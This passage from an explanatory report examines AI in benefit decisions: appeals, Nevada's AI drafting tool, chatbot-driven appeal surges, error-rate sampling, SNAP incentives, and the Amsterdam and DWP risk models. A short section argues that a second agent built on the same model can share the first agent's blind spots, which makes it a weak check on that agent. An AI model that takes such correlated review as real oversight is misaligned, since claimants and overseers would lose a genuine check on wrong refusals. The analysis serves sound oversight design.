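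Freiesleben and colleagues treat an explanation of how different data would change the result as weaker evidence. Such an explanation may show that the model is wrong about some similar cases, but not that it was wrong about this person. Their approach also takes the decision maker's standards as given, so while it would help the care worker prove that she complained, it wouldn't help her challenge the safety-contact rule.

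Some people object to the use of AI itself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes challengers who consider a particular use of AI inappropriate however well the system performs, and who turn to regulators, protests or the courts. An official deciding one claim can't settle that dispute.

### Whether an agent may review another agent

An agent can help with an appeal without deciding it. It could sort the care worker's chat, texts and resignation by date, list each point she disputes, and find earlier rulings on unsafe staffing. The reviewer can check all of this against the documents. A decision on whether she had good cause is harder to check, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

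A second agent built on the same model is a poor choice to handle an appeal. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checker with the same model, evidence and goal as the first agent can share its blind spots. They didn't measure this, but tests of correlated errors in language models support their argument.

An AI agent that reviews appeals could uphold many wrong refusals if it tends to repeat the first agent's mistakes. Suppose 200 people appeal against wrong refusals. A reviewer who errs in 5% of such cases, independently of the first agent, would uphold ten. A second agent that repeats the first one's mistake 80% of the time would uphold 160. The 80% is invented, but an agency can measure its own figure by giving the second agent files that the first is known to have decided wrongly.

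*Goldberg* required a decision maker who had not taken part in the first decision, so that the case would be considered by someone whose mind wasn't already made up. Using a fresh copy of the model would defeat that purpose, even if an agency argued that the copy qualifies because it has never processed the claim. The copy has the same tendencies that led to the refusal.

An agency could let an agent grant appeals and send every proposed rejection to a person. This works well when only the agency and the claimant are involved. In unemployment insurance, the employer is usually a party too, and may want its own hearing if the agent finds for the worker. The agent should therefore grant appeals only on points the employer doesn't dispute, and in the United States merit-staffing rules may rule out even that.

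### Nevada's tool for drafting rulings

Nevada has tried to keep the decision with a person while AI writes the first draft. In 2024, the state had more than 10,000 unresolved unemployment appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Its employment department had started working with Google in 2023.

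An official called an appeals referee still hears the claimant and the employer by video. AI software transcribes the hearing, compares it with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The referee checks the findings and the law before signing the decision.

The department's figures suggest that the tool saves a lot of time on complicated appeals but makes the simplest ones slower. In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials estimate that the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours for a person. Human review then adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes.

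Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, claims that the tool cut turnaround time by up to 75% and made decisions more consistent. But in March 2026 the department was still preparing to launch the tool after testing it on old appeals, so the 75% probably comes from tests or projections.

Problems with accuracy caused much of the delay. Under the contract, the tool's decisions must be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, so it could meet the target and still give referees 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both problems.

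The main safeguard is the referee, who has heard both sides and so doesn't depend on the AI's summary. This is an advantage over an official who sees only a file. Two state workers take part in each case. The data must stay in the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys. *AI could soon help decide whether you get unemployment benefits* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google may not use the data to train its model for other purposes.

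State senator Dina Neal objects that claimants' appeals go through the tool without their consent. Another senator, Skip Daly, expects staff to grow comfortable with it and rely on it too much. Junggab Son, a computer scientist who reviewed the contract and security documents, thought Google's platform was secure but worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too readily. An error could be hard to undo because a Nevada district court can't replace the referee's judgement with its own (*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, 2024).

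The tool now appears to be in use. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, says that the department has rolled it out and that claimants can't opt out. None of these accounts includes results from live appeals. The most useful results would show how often referees change a draft, and whether claimants and employers win as often as they did before.

### Why most wrong refusals stay wrong

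Even an excellent appeals process helps only the people who appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses claims from 5,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the process corrects 300 refusals and leaves 4,700 in place.

If *N* people receive a wrong refusal, a share *a* of them appeal and a share *w* of those win, the number corrected is:

*N* × *a* × *w*

With perfect reviewers, *w* would rise to 100%, but appeals would still correct only 500 refusals. Doubling the share of people who appeal would correct 600, even with the imperfect reviewers. So an agency that can fund either better hearings or clearer notices should first check how many people appeal.

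Real figures from private Medicare plans show a similar pattern. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reported that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed against about 12% of the plans' refusals to approve treatment. The plans reversed about 82% of the refusals they appealed against, at least in part, so about nine in ten of all refusals stood, whether they were right or wrong. The rates for unemployment claims may differ.

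The parties in *Mathews* argued over two figures that also look contradictory. The reversal rate was 58.6% for appealed reconsideration decisions but only 3.3% overall. The rates differ because they have different denominators. If they covered the same cases, at most about 6% of disability terminations reached that stage of appeal (3.3 / 58.6). The Court treated neither figure as decisive, partly because appellants could add evidence. In fiscal 1973, 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean that the first official had misjudged the original evidence.

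A low appeal rate doesn't mean that people accept the decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and many of the people accused in those cases hadn't seen the accusation. Others may have lacked the time or confidence to respond. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court quoted an article's observation that appealing takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have".

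### Claimants' own AI

AI assistants may change who appeals. The care worker could photograph her refusal letter and ask an assistant what to do. It might tell her that the texts matter more than her account of how tired she was, work out the deadline and draft a short letter. This removes part of the *Goldberg* majority's objection to written statements, since people who struggle to write can now get help. But someone who appeals by letter still can't see that the referee is puzzled and explain, and the assistant might produce thirty pages citing rulings that don't exist.

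In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for services that AI agents may already be straining. They use "agentic flooding" to mean a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Their definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search.

They used language models to search for cases in 12 countries and checked the results by hand. A case counted only if it had a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort of applying, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source that blamed AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three conditions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of these.

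In 87% of the cases, the cause was people using a chatbot to write a complaint or legal claim, which they then submitted themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own at scale. Longer or more complicated submissions were a problem in 90% of cases, and an increase in the number of submissions was a problem in 60%.

The closest example to the care worker's appeal comes from Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits. Some of these courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. Claimants now challenge costly refusals more often because doing so is easy, but there is no evidence that they win more often.

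The study can't establish how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and in some of those, demand began rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials may also find AI a convenient explanation for a backlog. But the search would have missed surges that nobody publicly linked to AI.

More appeals may be good news if many of the earlier refusals were wrong. Suppose that alongside its 5,000 wrong refusals, the agency correctly refuses 20,000 people, of whom 5% appeal. With the 500 appeals from wrongly refused people, it receives 1,500 in all. If AI assistants double both appeal rates and wrongly refused people still win 60% of the time, the agency receives 3,000 appeals and corrects 600 refusals instead of 300. At two hours each, the extra appeals take 3,000 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs, and entitled people wait longer if the agency doesn't hire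 anyone.

A fee is the quickest way to reduce the queue. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. But if a fee deterred everyone equally and cut appeals to 1,500, corrections would also fall to 300. In practice, it would deter poor claimants most. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees and similar obstacles to work, and worry that governments will choose them because everything else takes longer. A fee per appeal also wouldn't shorten a 4,000-page letter, and many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

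The slower options are better for claimants. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find out now which services are most exposed, add digital identity checks to them and settle which responses are legal. Identity checks let an agency limit repeated filings by one person without charging anyone, although people without a digital identity would need another way to appeal. An agency can also reduce appeals by making fewer mistakes. If the agency in the example halved its wrong refusals, it would receive 500 fewer appeals even if everyone used an assistant.

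The appeal form can also help by asking which fact or rule the claimant disputes, what evidence she has and what result she wants, with a short limit on each answer and room to attach documents. The care worker could complete it in a few minutes, with or without AI. The form also needs a space for objections the designer didn't foresee, such as an objection to a rule requiring a safety contact who doesn't exist. An assistant's polished prose isn't evidence of fraud, and the agency should check the texts themselves the same way whoever wrote the letter.

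Governments introduced AI tools of their own in response to 21 of the 84 surges. If the care worker's agency uses an agent to summarize long appeals for its reviewers, that adds another handoff, and the summary could leave out her texts a second time. The reviewer should open every attachment before he reads the summary.

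## Finding errors that affect many people

When the care worker wins her appeal, the agency pays only her. Others who resigned from homes without a safety contact may have received the same refusal, and because most of them will never appeal, the agency has to find them itself.

### A shared mistake and one caseworker's mistake

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a year from people who quit over safety, and 50 adjudicators share them equally. One adjudicator wrongly believes that only a complaint to a designated safety contact counts. She decides about 20 of the claims and her colleagues decide the rest, so differences between her decisions and theirs can reveal her mistake. A union representative may notice that two workers from the same home got opposite results, or a colleague covering her leave may question her refusals.

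If the eligibility agent's instructions contain the same belief, it affects all 1,000 claims, and no colleague decides differently. The checking agent may also miss the error, since agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. An auditor might even take the uniform refusals for a sign of quality.

A faulty instruction can also affect many human caseworkers at once. Sir Peter Schofield, the head of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), apologised to a committee of the UK Parliament for wrong guidance to staff on Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone disabled. He said the department now had the money to recheck those cases. It has also accepted 38 of the 40 recommendations in a review by Liz Sayce, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). But when people are given bad guidance, some of them usually depart from it, as Ontario's caseworkers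 did with their software, and the odd results give others a chance to notice the error.

A shared mistake is easier to correct once somebody finds it. The agency can change one instruction overnight, which is much faster than retraining 50 adjudicators. Its decision records can also show who was affected.

### The case for measuring error rates

Ho and colleagues argue that fairness in mass decisions requires an agency to know how often it is wrong. Their legal argument starts from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which made the risk of a wrong decision one of the factors that determine how much procedure a person is due. An agency that has never measured its error rate doesn't know what that risk is. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process.

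They build on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 1974 that agencies should use internal quality control to protect claimants. Court cases are a poor substitute for quality control because judges see one dispute at a time. The courts decided the Michigan cases largely on the wording of the notices and paid much less attention to how the agency had designed and supervised the fraud system.

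The argument also applies to decisions people make without AI. In Missouri, people applying for food assistance waited hours on the phone for a required interview because the state had too few staff, and the state then denied some of them for not completing it. A federal judge ordered the state to report its average call wait times and the share of denials that followed a missed interview.

Ho and colleagues accept that testing only AI would favour bad human services that nobody tests. They would match the amount of testing to the stakes and allow small pilots with a fallback. An agency with no figures for its human staff could collect those figures while the AI tool is running. Ho and colleagues also admit that no existing law explicitly requires all this.

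The US tax service shows that an agency can use test questions to find errors that affect many people. In 1974 it opened a telephone help line, and federal auditors later began calling with test questions. An early, small audit found about 87% of the answers correct, but by 1987 the auditors judged 38% wrong or incomplete. The tax service disputed their methods and built its own system of test calls. The help line's error rate was 9% by 2008, although callers were waiting longer.

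The tax service also tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask a caller. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. The auditors pointed out that the trial hadn't checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused to provide more money until the tax service had tested it further.

### An audit of 25 state chatbots

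To show how little testing states do, Ho and colleagues tried the chatbots they could find on 25 states' websites. They asked each one three questions about unemployment benefits:

| Question | Chatbots that gave a helpful answer, out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| How do I file a claim? | 14 |
| What documents do I need? | 8 |
| Am I eligible if I quit because of health issues? | 6 |

New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none of the questions. Georgia had said its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents. New Jersey's responded to that question by saying that pandemic benefits had ended, which might lead a claimant to think there was nothing left to apply for.

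Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI. They did much better on the three questions, so the researchers gave them 11 harder ones.

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or impossible to verify | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

None of the five chatbots agreed when a user insisted that being unhappy with a boss was enough to qualify. They were worse at dates and sums. Florida's chatbot correctly said that a claimant needed 1.5 times her best quarter's earnings of $3,000, which is $4,500, but then concluded that $7,000 wasn't enough. Mississippi's said a claimant had to have earned $780 over the whole base period, which is the 12 months of past earnings that count towards a claim. The state requires $780 in the best quarter alone.

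A claimant can tell when a chatbot fails to answer, but she is unlikely to notice a wrong threshold in a fluent reply, and satisfaction surveys won't reveal it either. Everyone who asks the same question may get the same wrong answer. US courts almost never let people hold the government to an official's bad advice.

Eleven questions are enough to find faults but too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong. The chatbots also change. In August 2024, Indiana's chatbot contradicted the state's handbook on several questions. Nobody knows whether claimants would do better by phone, because no state publishes the accuracy of its call centre. When researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021, fewer than 40% of the calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

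### When the average is good and the decision is wrong

Suppose the care worker's agency finds that 98% of its chain's decisions are correct. That figure is no evidence about whether she texted her manager, so she can still argue that the decision in her case was wrong. It may also include a group of people like her whose wrong refusals barely affect the total. If the safety-contact rule causes 200 wrong refusals in 100,000 claims, the overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, even if the chain refuses every member of that group.

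Ho and colleagues answer part of this objection. They want agencies to measure more than accuracy, including whether people understand their rights and get decisions on time. They also doubt that individual appeals do much to improve a system's accuracy, which is plausible when so few people appeal. But their argument isn't a reason for the care worker to accept a wrong decision.

Measurement and appeals therefore have to serve different purposes. The error rate helps the agency decide whether to keep using the chain, and staff can use it to help find people who never appealed. A hearing decides whether a particular claimant qualifies, and the agency shouldn't be able to cite its average error rate there as evidence against her.

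### What a sample of 400 can show

Suppose the agency draws 400 decisions at random, has adjudicators decide them again without seeing the results, and finds that 20 were wrong. The error rate in the sample is 5%. For a sample of *n* files with an error rate of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 5% of 400 sampled files contain errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The margin is nearly the same whether the agency decides 20,000 claims a year or two million. To halve it, the agency would need to sample 1,600 files.

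That is precise enough for the chain as a whole but not for small groups. If 2% of claimants speak little English, a sample of 400 will contain only about eight of their files. Even if the chain is wrong in 10% of their claims, twice the average, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight files contains an error (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If one of the eight contains an error, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 50%.

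The remedy is to sample more heavily from the groups the agency is worried about. In this invented example, it draws 200 files from claimants who speak little English and 400 from everyone else.

| Group | Claims | Files checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little English | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 400 |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 400 | 16 | 4% | 3,920 |

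The smaller group's rate now has a margin of about 5.5 points, so the gap is clearly real. To get the overall rate, the agency has to weight each group's rate by its share of claims, which gives 4.3%. If it divided the 56 errors by the 600 files instead, it would get 9.3% and might overreact.

The agency should check groups protected by discrimination law and groups whose claims are hard to assess, such as people with several employers, irregular pay or no documents. If it checks 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look unusual by chance, so it should confirm any surprising result with a fresh sample.

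Deciding a file again also misses evidence that was never collected. If the intake agent never asked about the care worker's texts, the second adjudicator won't find them in the file. For part of the sample, the adjudicator should phone the claimant and investigate as if the claim were new. This takes longer, but it is the only check described here that can measure what the agents failed to ask about.

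### Comparing the chain with people

An error rate of 5% could be higher or lower than that of the service the chain replaced. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an AI tool with the existing human service rather than with a vendor's promises. To make this comparison, the agency can keep sending a small random share of claims to adjudicators, who handle them from start to finish. The share must be random because a chain that escalates its difficult cases gives adjudicators the harder claims, which makes their error rate look worse.

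The direction of the differences also matters. Suppose the chain and the adjudicators each make mistakes in 5% of claims. If most of the chain's mistakes are wrongful refusals and most of the adjudicators' are overpayments, claimants are worse off with the chain.

The comparison has to continue after launch. When Wisconsin's auditors told the unemployment agency to keep checking its model's accuracy, the agency refused. It seems to have thought the auditors wanted it to retrain the model, which it considered necessary only after a significant change such as a new law. But claims can change without a new law, for example when a large employer starts using a new form.

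### Clusters of refusals and reversals

An agency can't deliberately sample a group it hasn't thought of, such as people whose employer has no safety contact. To find such groups, it can watch for unusual numbers in the data it already records.

The daily count of refusals is the fastest signal of an error that affects many people. If the chain decides 1,000 claims a day and normally refuses 30%, random variation will rarely move the count outside the range of about 257 to 343. If the count reaches 380 the day after a software update, the agency should investigate immediately. It should also count each reason for refusal separately, since a fault that affects ten people a day would be too small to notice in the total.

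Successful appeals take longer to arrive but are better evidence of a mistake. Suppose refusals under the safety-contact rule normally lead to three reversals a month, and one month there are nine. A count that high would occur by chance in about 0.4% of months. An agency that tracked 50 reasons for refusal would get a false alarm roughly every five months, which is acceptable if an alarm only leads somebody to read the files.

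A small cluster of reversed decisions can point to a large problem. If 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and 60% of those win, each reversal stands for about 17 wrong refusals, so nine reversals suggest about 150. But someone has to act on the pattern. Australia's welfare department lost hundreds of Robodebt cases one at a time and kept using averaged income to calculate debts.

### Halting, searching and repaying

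The agency should decide before launch what will make it stop using the system, because later it will have savings to protect and a backlog to worry about.

| What the agency finds | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| An appeal succeeds because an instruction was wrong | Corrects the instruction and searches for every decision that relied on it |
| Refusals for one reason rise far above their usual range | Pauses those refusals while staff read a sample the same day |
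| A group's error rate exceeds a limit set in advance | Sends that group's proposed refusals to staff |
| A new version of the model does worse on the test files | Goes back to the previous version |

The last step may need a contract clause. Ho and colleagues cite federal guidance from 2025 that encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version if a new one falls short.

A halt should normally apply to refusals, reductions and debt collection while approved payments continue. Otherwise the agency would protect some claimants by leaving others without money. The agency also needs staff to take over the chain's work during a halt. If the chain proposes 3,000 refusals a month and an adjudicator takes 20 minutes to review each one, the reviews require 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time staff. An agency that has already dismissed those staff would struggle to halt the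 chain.

The next step is to find everyone the mistake affected. People affected by the safety-contact rule are easy to find because each decision record lists the rules applied. Dropped evidence is harder to trace because no refusal letter mentions the texts that the intake agent left out. The agency could search the original chats for words such as "texted" or "messaged" and compare them with the summaries. An AI agent suits this job because an official can rule out a false match in a few minutes. Staff should check that the search finds the care worker's own file, then read a sample of the files it did not flag.

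Finally, the agency should pay people without waiting for them to apply. Suppose the search finds 600 people who are each owed $3,000. If they have to claim the money and only a fifth do, the agency pays 120 people and keeps the $1.44 million it owes to the rest. Where the record already proves entitlement, the agency can pay and explain why. Where it needs one more fact, it can write to ask for it, ignoring any appeal deadline that has passed. It also has to cancel penalties and tell any other office that used the wrong decision.

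Michigan eventually reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed, but it didn't finish until two years after it stopped making findings automatically.

### What food assistance rewards

Whether an agency looks for wrongful refusals depends partly on how much they cost it. Under SNAP, the US food assistance programme, some mistakes will soon cost agencies a lot of money, while others will still cost them almost nothing.

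The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits. Blake reports that under the new law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, and based on that year's figures, 35 states could have to contribute. A contributing state whose residents receive $1 billion a year in benefits would owe between $50 million and $150 million.

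Software that finds errors looks cheap by comparison. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that scores cases for risk, and West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. Michigan's tool, which checks cases before staff approve them, flagged $150,000 in potential errors across 17,500 reviews in three months, or less than $9 per review. The state hasn't disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls such systems "untested".

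The payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional. It doesn't count eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. A separate federal measure, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, covers those cases, but it doesn't determine what a state has to pay.

In a simplified example, a state pays $100 million in benefits, $10 million of it in error. Its software flags cases worth $12 million, and the state shouldn't pay $6 million of that.

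| What the state does | Benefits paid | Errors left | Payment error rate | Withheld from eligible people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the flags | $100 million | $10 million | 10% | $0 |
| Investigates and refuses only the wrong payments | $94 million | $4 million | 4.26% | $0 |
| Refuses everything flagged | $88 million | $4 million | 4.55% | $6 million |

Investigating lowers the error rate by only about 0.3 percentage points more than refusing everyone, and both get the state below 6%. Under the formula, the state has hardly any financial reason to investigate. No state has said it refuses people because of a flag. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their tools only assist caseworkers, and Nevada says its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. But a caseworker under pressure to reduce the error rate could get a similar result by demanding more documents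 from everyone the software flags, since some eligible people will give up.

A state could counter this by publishing wrongful refusals alongside its payment errors and by making its software look for both. It should also measure how often flags are wrong and how many flagged people drop out before a decision.

### Amsterdam tests a model and stops

Amsterdam measured whom its software wrongly suspected, and then abandoned the software. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025.

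The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications to help decide which the city should investigate. The developers left out nationality and gender, but tests on past cases showed that the model still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. They then changed how much weight it gave to different training examples, which reduced the gap in the tests.

The city then tried the model on live applications in 2023. The bias reversed, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and the city ended the project.

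The correction had worked on old cases but failed on new ones, and the city found this out only because it kept checking results by group during the pilot. The pilot was also easier to stop than a system that had already replaced staff.

### Britain tests a model for Universal Credit reviews

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions checks some claims through Targeted Case Reviews, which can find overpayments, underpayments or possible fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*). In December 2024 a minister told parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose cases for these reviews (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024)).

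The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

On 9 October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures. The reply is consistent with the test, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But claimants picked by the model still have to go through a review, which can uncover suspected fraud.

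The department's record with an older model shows why the test should measure how many flags are wrong. That model flags risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular one. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, it is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests. Most of its flags may still be wrong. If 2% of ordinary requests and 6% of flagged ones were fraudulent, 94 of every 100 flagged people would have done nothing wrong.

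In December 2025 the DWP told parliament that it had no programme of random checks to measure fraud in advance requests. It could only infer that such fraud cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024/25. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after review. Without random checks, the department can't tell how much fraud the model misses.

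The department has at least examined that model's effects on different groups. Its *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis*, which it carried out itself, considers statistical disparities alongside the model's performance, the risk of fraud and the safeguards for claimants.

For the new test, the department could review a random set of claims alongside those the model picks, without telling staff which are which. It would then learn how many errors the model misses, whether it picks some groups too often, and whether it finds people who are owed money as readily as people who owe it.
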